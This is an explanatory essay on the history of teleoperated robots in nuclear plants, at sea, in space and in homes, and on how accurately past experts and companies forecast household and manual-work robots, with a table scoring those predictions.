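# What the history of teleoperated robots implies for forecasts of autonomous physical labor

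## What teleoperation is and why it bears on forecasts

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot's movements from a distance, continuously or nearly so. The person uses an input device and a screen or headset. The robot is often somewhere dangerous or expensive to reach, such as a reactor building, the sea floor or an orbiting spacecraft. Engineers built the first remote arms in the 1940s to handle radioactive material. In 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid that a company employee can control remotely to do a customer's laundry.

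For about as long as teleoperated robots have existed, people have predicted that they would soon work without an operator. The history of teleoperation bears on those predictions because a person or a program can control the same motors, fingers and cameras. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995), a survey for the US government's science advisers, noted that teleoperated and autonomous robots use the same or similar hardware, and that any robot arm becomes a "telerobot" once someone connects a suitable hand controller to it.

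Teleoperation lets a forecaster assess a robot's body separately from its control. If a person can clear a table by operating a robot remotely, its arms and fingers are good enough for that task, and engineers mostly still lack the perception and control to automate it. If a skilled operator cannot do it, the result is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the robot or in the link between robot and operator.

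### How a person drives a distant robot

In the oldest arrangement, the operator holds one jointed arm, and a second arm on the far side of a wall copies its movements. In electronic versions, sensors read the joint angles of the operator's arm, a computer converts them into a position and orientation for the hand, and motors move the remote arm to match. The input arm usually covers less space than the remote one, so the operator presses a button to disconnect them, moves the input arm back to a comfortable position and reconnects, like lifting a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. The alternative is rate control, in which the tilt of a joystick sets the arm's speed. Astronauts operated the space shuttle's arm this way, with one joystick to shift the gripper and another to turn it.

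Newer systems use video game hardware. In *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024), which describes a humanoid for nursing tasks, the operator wears a headset showing the view from the robot's camera and holds two commercial game controllers. Squeezing a trigger closes the gripper. The team had used gloves with touch feedback in an earlier competition but switched to controllers, which were easier to put on and had buttons.

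The camera view is a poor replacement for being there. *Working From Home* (Haugo, 2018), a history of robot displays, describes the "keyhole" effect, in which the operator sees only a small part of the scene and has to piece together the rest. At the World Trade Center site in 2001, a search robot caught on a metal rod, and its operator could not tell from the video what was holding it.

Force feedback restores some of the missing sense of touch by using motors in the input device to push back against the operator's hand when the remote hand meets resistance. The National Research Council described the ideal as a weightless, perfectly stiff connection between hand and tool, but real devices have friction and weak motors. The returned force also moves the operator's hand, which moves the robot, which changes the force. This loop can make the system shake even when each part is stable on its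 own. Many designers use simpler feedback or none. The nursing humanoid's controllers only vibrate when a gripper touches something, so the operator can tell there is contact but has to guess how hard the grip is. *SPOT* (2026), a system for driving humanoids through a stereo headset, has no touch or force feedback, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Delay is another difficulty. Computation adds a few milliseconds, computer networks 10 to 100 milliseconds, and chains of satellite links several seconds. The operator overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way, which Haugo compares to adjusting a shower whose water takes a moment to respond to the tap. In 1963 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT whose work shaped the field, found that operators of delayed arms move a little, stop, and wait for the picture to catch up, which is safe but very slow.

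A predictor display shows a simulated arm that responds at once, ahead of the delayed video. The National Research Council said this could cut task time by up to half under ideal conditions. One of those conditions was that the arm interact little with outside objects that the model leaves out. Assembling small loose parts doesn't meet that condition, and most housework presumably doesn't either. Delay also remains a problem despite better networks. *SPOT* calls camera delay a major bottleneck, and *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) calls communication delay a fundamental challenge.

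Unlike a remote human operator, a program running on the robot itself has no network delay and can read the force sensors directly. A human operator's performance in a test is therefore closer to a lower bound on what the hardware can do than to an upper bound.

### From direct control to full autonomy

Delay also pushed Sheridan and Ferrell toward supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and occasionally steps in while the machine carries out the movements. The operator tells the arm where to go, and a computer at the far end finds a path and follows it, so a delayed picture does no harm. The operator may also take over completely for a while (traded control) or steer some motions while the computer handles others (shared control).

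Supervision itself takes work, since someone has to instruct the machine and then watch it. The National Research Council reasoned that driving the robot directly is quicker for very simple tasks, and that instructions for very complex tasks are too hard to give. Supervisory control is worthwhile for the tasks in between. Better software widens that middle range, and much of the progress toward autonomy consists of widening it.

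In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from fully human to fully automatic. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything. Shneiderman (2020) reprints and criticizes the list in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

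A robot that fetches a drink from a kitchen can operate at several points on such a scale. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a study of robots for daily living, offered users three settings. In the first, the user steers the robot with eye movements, selects the object by looking at it, and triggers each action through electrodes on the scalp. In the second, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there on its own, but the user still chooses the object and gives the main commands. In the third, the user selects only the drink, and the robot does the driving and grasping. If someone instead used a headset and hand controllers to guide the same gripper to the glass, the robot would be under direct control, though an observer might see almost the same thing in all four cases.

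Even the study's lowest setting mixes levels of automation, because the person controls the wheels more directly than the fingers. Critics have raised this problem with any single scale. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into four stages (gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), and a machine may be highly automated at one stage but not at another. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman goes further and argues that human control and automation are separate dimensions, so a good design can have plenty of both.

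"Level of autonomy" is a poor measure to extrapolate in a forecast. *Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods* includes one that is easier to count, which is how long a robot can run before a person has to interrupt it. This measure also covers remote assistance, in which a distant person helps a mostly autonomous robot when it is stuck or uncertain.

### What counts as autonomous physical labor

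Autonomous physical labor means paid or household manual work that a robot completes with no person driving it, at useful speed and reliability, and cheaply enough that someone would choose it.

Speed here means speed relative to a person working by hand, and how fast a robot must be to be useful depends on the setting. A robot that takes all night to wash the dishes may suit a family but be useless to a restaurant. Reliability means how often the robot completes the whole job. If a chore has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each 95 percent of the time, with no way to recover from a mistake, it finishes the chore only about 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the 20th power), even though its performance on any single step would look convincing.

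On cost, Fortune (2025) set NEO's $20,000 price against a housekeeper at about $170 to $220 a visit, and worked out that weekly visits at the upper rate would cost as much in under two years. That comparison leaves out a wage. The same article has a remote operator carrying out the chores, and somebody must pay for those hours. Let *r* be the time the robot takes divided by the time the job takes by hand; for a fully driven robot this is the time ratio. Let *N* be the operator ratio, the number of robots one operator can serve, and *c* the machine's cost per hour. The robot is then cheaper than a local worker only if

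*r* × (remote wage / *N* + *c*) < local wage.

If each robot needs its own operator and a task takes three times as long by teleoperation as by hand, teleoperation is cheaper than local labor only if the operator earns less than a third of the local wage, even before counting the cost of the machine. When one operator runs ten robots, the operator's wage has little effect, and the comparison depends mainly on the machine's cost and speed.

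The fourth test, no driver, is the one most easily hidden from view. A worker in a distant office is still a worker.

A filmed demonstration alone meets none of these tests. It shows one success, which may be sped up or the best of many attempts, and gives no price. It often doesn't disclose who or what was in control. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (Token Runner, 2026), a small website's count of ten robot makers' videos, found that the makers described three as autonomous, partly labeled one and said nothing either way about five. It did not check the tenth. Any label is also only the maker's claim. In July 2026, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) relayed a *WIRED* report that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely driven some of the movements in a video of NEO's new hands. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) praised the robot's skill under teleoperation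 and added that he had yet to see any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish.

A video of a teleoperated robot picking grapes is still fair evidence of what its fingers can do, and would mislead only someone who took it as evidence about its software.

### Moravec's paradox and learning from people

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is Moravec's paradox: tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. For example, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining the cats in a photograph only in the 2010s. Moravec thought evolution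 explained the difference, since seeing and moving rely on a vast inheritance of unconscious skill, while abstract reasoning is a recent and thin addition.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines (judging how bright an image is) or hard for both (predicting stock prices), but researchers seldom discuss them. The tasks they do discuss would suggest a paradox whether or not one exists. The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning brought a sudden jump around 2012. This seems to be a sound criticism of using the paradox to make forecasts. It is a weaker objection to the narrower observation about robots' hands, which accurately describes the decades after 1988. But that observation doesn't show how long the pattern will last,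 and a jump like the one in vision could end it.

One candidate for such a jump is learning from demonstration, which means training a policy (the learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements) on recordings of people doing the task. Teleoperation suits this well because the robot's own cameras and motors record what it sensed and how it moved at each moment. People can also demonstrate things they cannot easily specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026). In behavior cloning, the simplest version, the policy learns to copy the recorded action in each situation. The main weakness, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls covariate shift, is that the robot in use encounters situations unlike those in the recordings, so a policy that imitates the recordings closely can still fail at the job.

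### Three roles, three inferences

In teaching slides on telesystems, Robin Murphy asks whether they are a "necessary/temporary evil" or a different style of AI. There are at least three possible answers, and the choice among them matters for timelines for autonomous physical labor.

Teleoperation may be a lasting substitute for autonomy, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued. In *Toward a Remotely-Manned Energy and Production Economy* (1979), he proposed versatile mechanical hands and estimated that they would take 10 to 20 years to develop. In *Telepresence* (1980), he put the cost at perhaps $1 billion and imagined a laborer in Botswana or India selling manual skills in Japan or Antarctica. His plan did not require robots to work autonomously. If this view is right, decades of successful teleoperation are no sign that autonomy is near, and may even delay it by removing the reason to fund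 it. Manual work would move between countries before it disappeared, and output would still depend on the number of operators. Mature industries in which each machine still has its own operator after many years would be evidence for this view.

Or teleoperation may be temporary, with people doing whatever the software cannot yet do. Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*, a post to a mailing list on AI teaching, described NEO's human operators as an interim strategy until the company had enough training data. On this view, forecasters can measure the intervention rate, which is how often robots need help per hour or per task, and use its decline to project when it will become negligible. The projection is reliable only if the remaining cases are no harder than those already solved and the work itself has stayed the same. A company can also lower its intervention rate by accepting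 easier jobs.

In the third role, teleoperation is a source of training data, so the hours people spend driving robots become a leading indicator of autonomy. The date of autonomy then depends on how quickly recordings accumulate and how much each additional hour improves the policy. This inference holds only if success rates keep rising with more demonstrations, including in rooms and with objects that the recordings did not cover. If success rates level off early, more hours of driving would not bring the date closer.

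The roles overlap in practice. 1X tells NEO's owners that they can book an employee to guide the robot through a chore it has not learned, "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". That visit does a cleaner's work, fills a gap in the software and adds to the training set. Counting operators or hours driven therefore cannot distinguish the three accounts. The test is whether the same robot needs less human help with the same chore in its third year than in its first.

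## Past forecasts of household and manual-work robots, scored

Until recently, nobody recorded how often household robots needed help, so anyone who wanted to know when robots would do the chores had to rely on guesses, and many of the dates guessed have now passed.

Two lists of forecasts from the 1960s, each covering dozens of subjects, include robots. Such lists give a fairer sample to score than famous predictions, which people tend to remember because they failed badly or came uncannily true.

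### The RAND panel of 1964

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a California research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, began asking experts when various technologies would arrive. It used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately. Each expert answered a questionnaire, read a summary of everyone's answers and some of the dissenters' reasons, and answered again. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, counted 82 participants on six panels, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. On average, a panel returned only 14 or 15 questionnaires per round.

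Gordon and Helmer charted the automation panel's median estimate of the year by which each of 25 developments would have an even chance of having happened. Number 16 was the widespread use of robot services for refuse collection, as "household slaves" and as sewer inspectors. The panel's date for it lies between 1979 and 1990, because the chart is in date order and those are the medians for number 12, automatic decision-making in management, and number 18, a machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test.

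The forecast failed on any ordinary reading. The floor cleaner is the only common household robot. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Sewer inspection is arguably another success, since utilities routinely send wheeled cameras down pipes, but a technician usually drives the camera. The panel did not specify whether a machine driven by a person counted as a robot service, and most later forecasts don't either.

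Missing an even-odds date is a small error. But the organizers also asked each expert for the year by which they would be 90 percent confident, and Gordon and Helmer found that it was typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the even-odds year. If robot services followed that pattern, the panel was 90 percent confident of having them by some year between 1991 and 2011, and missing that date is a much worse error.

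Gordon and Helmer were more cautious than their panel. In their sketch of the year 2000 they expected "many menial robot services", but they put household robots on a more speculative list of things conceivable by 2100, which is still 74 years away. They also warned that robots taking over menial services could leave much of the population without suitable employment. The panel had considered a law to protect household and service jobs from automation, and rated it ineffective, undesirable and unlikely to pass.

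The dates depended heavily on wording. The science panel's median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds, as the organizers reworded the question and fed back the answers. The organizers stopped asking the space panel about intelligent robots for exploring hostile places after its answers diverged too widely. Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would come gradually. Household robots are one such gradual development, so an exact figure for how many years late they are would mean little.

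In a short RAND retrospective on the exercise, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) credits the experts with foreseeing artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation, and lists the control of gravity among the misses. She notes that robotics has eliminated some jobs but does not mention the forecast of household robots. The complete list of forecasts is more useful for scoring because a short retrospective can cover only some of them.

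### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Two entries concern manual work: automated or more mechanized housekeeping and home maintenance, and extensive use of robots and machines "slaved" to humans.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) had eight technical experts rate all hundred forecasts from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What?", as in what were they thinking). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45 percent met that threshold. Pervasive business use of computers was among the four best-rated forecasts,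 and two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. Many entries are quite radical, so Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker than a 90 percent success rate, but he rejected that reading because of a second, shorter table of "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities as high as 83 percent. They must have thought the hundred main entries were even more likely, so a success rate of 45 percent implies gross overconfidence. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody polled other experts on the same list in 1967, so it is unknown whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries would have.

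A pass or a fail on the two manual-work entries can mean little, and even perfect ratings on both would not be evidence that anyone had foreseen autonomous physical labor. "More mechanized" housekeeping is a low bar, which a generous judge could say the microwave oven meets. Engineers of the period called the remote half of a teleoperated arm the "slave," so the robot entry could come true even if every machine still had its own operator.

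### Individual forecasts

Individual predictions are a less reliable sample, but they cover more recent years. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made the boldest of the early ones. He wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The prediction included both manual and mental work, and by 1985 it had failed for both.

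A year earlier, in a *New York Times* article imagining the World's Fair of 2014, the novelist Isaac Asimov predicted that robots would exist by then but would be "neither common nor very good". This was about right, and it shows that not everyone in the 1960s expected mechanical servants soon.

In August 1967 the New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000* passed on a report from New York that Americans could expect computers and robots in the home by 2000. Many American homes had a computer by then, but the forecast was wrong about robots.

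Later forecasters chose later dates. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that robots would do our household chores by 2019 (Taipei Times, 2023). Elon University's timeline of expert predictions made between 2000 and 2006 lists "ubiquitous robots" for the period from 2016 to 2025. The phrase is vague, but robots that do general manual work were not ubiquitous anywhere in 2025.

The most recent forecast to come due was made by a manufacturer. In July 2024 Elon Musk wrote that Tesla would have "genuinely useful humanoid robots in low production" for its own use the following year. In January 2026 he told investors that the robot, Optimus, was not yet in material use in Tesla's factories. Companies set targets partly to promote their products and partly to hurry their engineers, so this miss is weaker evidence about expert judgment than the RAND panel's. But Musk was forecasting only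 18 months ahead, about a robot his own company was funding.

### Minsky's plan for remote hands

Minsky's forecast was for a machine with a human operator, and it included a budget and a program of work. He allowed 10 to 20 years. Engineers would spend the first decade developing basic instruments, meaning the mechanics, sensors, control theory and the operator's side of the link, and the second making them rugged, reliable and natural to use. He compared the technical scope to designing a new military aircraft, and thought a remote-controlled economy was possible by the twenty-first century if planning began at once.

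The goal was a five-fingered hand on a mobile body that could work wherever people can. He wrote that the remote hands then on sale were little better than pliers and could not use ordinary scissors. The arm on the research submarine *Alvin* was good for picking up samples, but "you couldn't tie a knot with it".

Minsky thought teleoperation technology had stopped evolving around 1960. He blamed this partly on research funds shrinking as costs rose, but more on engineers being too clever at solving immediate problems. Suppose a mechanical hand could join two pipes if one of its fingers had an extra joint. Adding the joint means adding a control channel and a sensor, changing the software and retraining the operators. It is cheaper to redesign the pipe fitting so that the old claw can manage. Engineers sensibly make this choice each time, so the hand never improves. When an accident like the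 one at Three Mile Island happens, nobody can turn a valve from a distance. He also complained that telepresence had "never been anybody's baby". NASA, for example, got money for particular missions but none for improving manipulators in general.

Minsky expected autonomy to come later. As robotics advanced, many operators would turn their tasks over to the robots and become supervisors, and eventually computers would control the same sensors and motors. He called this inevitable but gave no date. Laboratory programs had already assembled a bearing at MIT and a pump at Stanford, but he considered the programs too undependable for practical use and said machines that could do all our work were "a long way off".

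This forecast is hard to score. Its 10 to 20 years assumed a centrally organized program costing about $1 billion, and no such program followed, so strictly speaking the forecast was never tested. The hands did not arrive by 2000, and in 2018 Brooks still expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030. For most of the period, robots lacked good hands as well as good software, so the missed forecasts of household robots reflect both problems.

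Minsky appended a news report in which a French official used such a forecast to answer a safety concern. Engineers had disclosed cracks in two new French nuclear plants and pointed out that nobody could repair them once the reactors were running, because there were no suitable robots. The official replied that the cracks would cause no trouble for five or six years, and that from 1981 France would have robots able to repair them automatically. The government authorized the plants to load their fuel.

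### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a set of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and he has scored them in public every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Some also give a year by which he expected the event to happen.

Four of the forecasts concern household and manual work. Dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 ("I hope!"). A robot that can get around almost any US home, despite steps and clutter, would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would come no earlier than 2028. Robots that carry a package the last 10 yards, from the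 vehicle to just inside the front door, would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2025 and deployed no earlier than 2028.

In mid-2026 Brooks marked the elder-care and delivery predictions as correct, about 18 months before they came due, because more than eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. He wrote that nobody had shown a robot repeatedly doing even one of the elder-care tasks. For delivery, he cited a 2019 film by a carmaker and a humanoid company, in which a robot carries a package up three steps in easy surroundings, and said he had seen no plausible demonstration since. He had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot getting around a home, only humanoids on what he called movie sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people.

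The early call on elder care looks safe, because a machine that lifts frail people would need long safety trials after its first good demonstration, and little time was left for them. Delivery is more open to dispute, because the result depends on what counts as robot delivery. Brooks excludes today's food-delivery robots because each delivery involves at least three people: one who loads the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who can take over. A company whose robot carried parcels indoors with an operator on call would say it had deployed what he described.

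Brooks has also changed his scoring rules. In about 2025 he began claiming credit even when a technology seemed to have arrived well before his date, arguing that it was not what its promoters had promised. His main example is Waymo, the robotaxi company, whose cars can receive instructions from remote staff. In the 2026 update he moved in the other direction and agreed to count such services toward his prediction about driverless taxis in 50 cities, which he still expects to hold. He explains both changes openly, but he is still the one interpreting his own predictions.

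A more basic limit is that a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the robot arrives before then. It is equally correct if the robot arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never. Brooks's robot predictions therefore show that he was right to doubt his more excited contemporaries, but give little evidence that he knows when the robots will come. When he did commit to a latest date, he too has tended to set it too early. He concedes that frequent suborbital tourist flights did not arrive by 2026, and that his 2031 deadline for a city to clear human drivers from a large area is "in grave danger". He now says he was far too optimistic about research funding for elder-care robots.

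### The record so far

| Forecast | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panel, 1964 (Gordon and Helmer) | Widespread robot services for refuse, housework and sewers | Between 1979 and 1990 (even odds) | Missed; only floor cleaners are common in homes |
| Asimov, 1964 | Robots exist but are neither common nor very good | 2014 | Correct |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
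| Press report, 1967 (New Zealand Press Association) | Computers and robots in American homes | 2000 | Right on computers, wrong on robots |
| Minsky, 1980 | Dexterous remote hands, given $1 billion | 1990 to 2000 | Condition unmet; no such hands by 2000 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 (Taipei Times) | Robots do household chores | 2019 | Missed |
| Expert statements, 2000–2006 (Elon University) | Ubiquitous robots | 2016 to 2025 | Missed, on most readings |
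| Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory robot that can get around nearly any home | Before 2026 | Correct |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robot giving elderly people several kinds of physical help | Before 2028 | On course; he scored it correct early |
| Brooks, 2018 | No deployed robot for the last 10 yards of delivery | Before 2028 | On course; he scored it correct early |
| Musk, 2024 | Useful humanoids at work inside Tesla | 2025 | Missed |

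Every forecast in the table that robots would be doing general manual work by a certain date has failed, and the forecasts that held up said robots would not be doing it. But the rows are far from independent. Kahn had worked at RAND, and the forecasters of the 1960s read the same books and shared the same expectations about automation, so several of them making the same mistake is about as much evidence as one of them making it.

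### Were forecasters early only about robots?

If people had correctly predicted when everything else would happen, the record of these forecasts would suggest something peculiar about manual work. The RAND study allows a comparison because the same panel also predicted, in the same months, when mental work would be automated.

Item 5 on the panel's chart was the automation of office work and services, "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force". Its place in the chart's order puts the median forecast between 1974 and 1979. The panel expected grammatically correct machine translation by 1979 at the latest, and its IQ-test machine by 1990. All of these forecasts were decades early. *The Futurists*, a Time essay from the same period, quoted a forecast that by 1984 there "just won't be enough work to go around", and predicted that by 2000 machines would produce so much that every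 American would in effect be independently wealthy.

The forecasts for mental work then began to come true. Fluent machine translation spread in the 2010s, and in the 2020s general-purpose language models began answering test questions and doing a good deal of office work. In 2010, the RAND chart's forecasts for offices and for housework were both badly overdue, and the record gave little reason to expect either to come true first. The panel's errors about robots were therefore ordinary when it made them, and manual work stands out now because its forecasts are still overdue.

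Outside automation, the panels expected advances in space travel and fusion too early but underestimated population growth. Gordon and Helmer used the panels' answers to sketch a future with a permanent lunar base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000, and the science panel's median date for controlled fusion power was 1986. The panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but Bauman notes that there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

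A larger sample points the same way, but it also suggests that forecasters have no general habit of expecting things too soon. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including the RAND report and *The Year 2000*, and had enough evidence to analyze 423. A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years either way. By that rule, the RAND panel's window for robot services had closed by 1998. Overall, the forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early.

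Mullins, however, defines timing error as the gap between the predicted date and the actual one, so an event that hasn't happened yet has no timing error. The average therefore leaves out the forecasts that have missed by the widest margin, such as household robots and Mars landings, until they come true. The "equally likely to be early or late" finding applies only to events that eventually happened.

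According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, against 50 percent or less in each of the other eight fields. Their best computing forecasts concerned the spread of equipment, such as business computers and satellite broadcasts. The RAND panel's forecasts on mental work, which did poorly, concerned machines that would do a person's thinking. Forecasters were good at predicting that computers would become cheap and common, but much worse at predicting what computers would be able to do.

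Albright attributes the success of computing forecasts to steady trends. Capability rose and cost fell year after year, each improvement funded the next, and forecasters could extrapolate. Mullins likewise found that forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Almost none of the household-robot forecasts rested on such a trend. The RAND panel had no data over time on the cost of a robot hand or the share of chores a machine could finish, and neither did Kurzweil's contemporaries. Their dates were opinions, so a forecast made today from measured intervention or success rates would not necessarily have the same record of accuracy.

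### What a record of lateness can show

The record justifies distrust of confident dates. The RAND panel was probably 90 percent sure of robot services by 2011. Kahn and Wiener were about as sure of a list of predictions, 45 percent of which proved right, and Musk's forecast was wrong at a range of 18 months. When an expert or a company confidently names a year for household robots, past experience suggests spreading the probability over a much wider range of years, mostly later ones.

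A long run of failed forecasts cannot show that capable household robots are still far away. Someone who had predicted "not this year" every year since 1965 would have been right 62 times in a row. If a capable household robot goes on sale in 2030, that person will have been right in 65 of 66 years, or 98 percent, but wrong in the year that mattered, when the robot arrived. The score would be nearly the same if the robot came in 2060, so the record so far can't help anyone choose between those dates. Machine translation also had a long run of failed forecasts, and nothing in that run indicated when it would end.

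How relevant the missed forecasts are also depends on why they missed. If the main obstacle was that nobody paid for good hands, as Minsky believed, heavy spending on hands should shorten the remaining wait, and the old misses lose much of their relevance. If the obstacle was the perception and control that Moravec described, better hands will help less, and progress will depend on whether learning from demonstration can supply what earlier software lacked. Unlike a list of missed dates, tests in which a person drives the robot can distinguish between these explanations, because they keep the hardware and replace the software with a human operator.

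How late robots are is also a poor measure of how late automation is. Minsky's pipe fitting is one of many examples. Another is item 16, the RAND panel's prediction that robots would collect refuse. In many American cities, a single driver now does the job from the cab of a truck, using a mechanical arm that lifts a standard bin. Even without robots, redesigned bins let fewer people do the work than in 1964. Item 16 failed as a prediction about robots but did rather better as a prediction about how much human labor refuse collection would need, which matters more for the economy.

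## Teleoperated machines in nuclear plants, the sea, space and surgery

People have remotely operated robots for decades in nuclear plants, under the sea, in space and in surgery. Machines in all four fields now do some things on their own, mainly traveling and carrying out plans that people prepared. People still control nearly all of the grasping, cutting and repairing. How long a field has used these robots explains little about how autonomous they are, since the oldest field is among the least automated. Autonomy went furthest where keeping a person at the controls was hardest, or where software could plan the whole job beforehand.

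### Nuclear plants

In the late 1940s Raymond Goertz and other engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, built a pair of tongs that copied the movements of a handle on the other side of a shielding wall. The laboratory's report, *Master-Slave Manipulator*, called it the first known machine of its kind. According to Haugo, the operator worked behind a meter of concrete, watched through a small window and could feel when the tongs had gripped something. By 1954 Goertz had an electric version. Its motors spared the operator the effort of moving the remote arm, and television cameras let him sit much farther away.

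After that, the equipment in the plants changed little. *Human Factors in Space Telepresence* (Akin, Howard and Oliveira, 1983), an MIT report for NASA, noted that the nuclear industry still used 1960s technology despite some forty years of experience. Radiation damages solid-state electronics, which was a reason to keep computers away from the work. Pegman (2003), in *Teleoperation*, found that most nuclear, undersea and military users still drove their robots directly, watching a small video picture and using either a joystick or a small copy of the arm. Many had lost force feedback when they switched from mechanical linkages to electronics. Pegman, who ran a robotics company, thought parts of these jobs would be trivial to automate, but wrote that "supervisory control is nowhere in sight".

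The cleanup at Fukushima, where three reactors melted down in 2011, is the hardest current test of teleoperated machines. Early on, operators sent a tracked robot called Quince on six missions to climb stairs, open doors and measure radiation, until its cable broke and stranded it on the third floor of Unit 2. In June 2026 the plant's owner, TEPCO, began using a remotely controlled crane to remove the 615 fuel assemblies in that unit's pool. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) put the radiation beside the pool at up to 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour. At 5 millisieverts an hour, a worker would need only four hours to receive the 20 millisieverts that international guidelines allow per year on average.

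The melted fuel is much harder to reach. According to Ida's *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (2026), the three reactors hold 880 tons of debris. By October 2026, TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total. That month it put a robotic arm into Unit 2 to spend about half a year cutting away rails and cables with water jets and collecting images and 3D data. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reported that the next retrieval, due in 2027, would probably yield several grams.

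Better software would not have made this quick, because engineers do not yet know what is inside the reactors, and there is no similar reactor to train a program on. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* by 김 (2026) relayed a report in the business daily Nikkei that the Japanese government and TEPCO would nevertheless set up a consortium within the year to discuss AI-controlled robots, including drones for surveys and arms that cut pipes. TEPCO plans to start large-scale debris removal at Unit 3 in fiscal 2037.

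### Under the sea

In 1966 the US Navy used a cable-controlled vehicle to recover a nuclear bomb that had fallen into the sea from an aircraft. Oil companies then began using these vehicles as their wells went deeper than divers could safely work. Akin and colleagues described a typical commercial job, in which the vehicle cleans part of a structure with a water jet and the pilot inspects the welds for cracks through a television camera. The jet stirs up sediment that hides the weld, and the current keeps pushing the vehicle out of position.

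Engineers have since automated the vehicle much more than its arms. A modern work vehicle can hold its depth, heading and often its position by itself while a pilot on the ship operates the arms. Survey vehicles map the seafloor along preprogrammed routes without a pilot.

The two kinds of vehicle differ mainly in that one has a cable, which carries live video up and commands down so that a pilot can work the arms continuously. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which carries little data and takes more than a second to make the round trip for each kilometer of distance. Nobody can steer a hand well over such a link, so the untethered vehicles had to become autonomous, and they mostly do jobs that need no hands.

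### Space and the cost of delay

Signal delay does the same thing in space, and its cost follows a simple rule. In the MIT experiment that revealed operators' move-and-wait habit, people used a simple remote arm to grasp a small block, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, concluded that one could predict the time a delayed task would take from measurements made without delay. In simplified form:

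time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without delay and the operator has to stop and check eight times. With a delay of 3.2 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it takes about 37 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the method to more complex tasks and found that most operators adopted the move-and-wait strategy without being told to. In later experiments, delay added the most time to the final, precise positioning, and one simulation showed no loss of accuracy.

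The rule also explains why supervisory control helps. The operator checks once per command instead of once per small movement, so there are fewer waits, though the delay itself is no shorter. On Mars, where a signal's round trip can take 20 minutes, those eight waits would add 2 hours and 40 minutes to a ten-second task.

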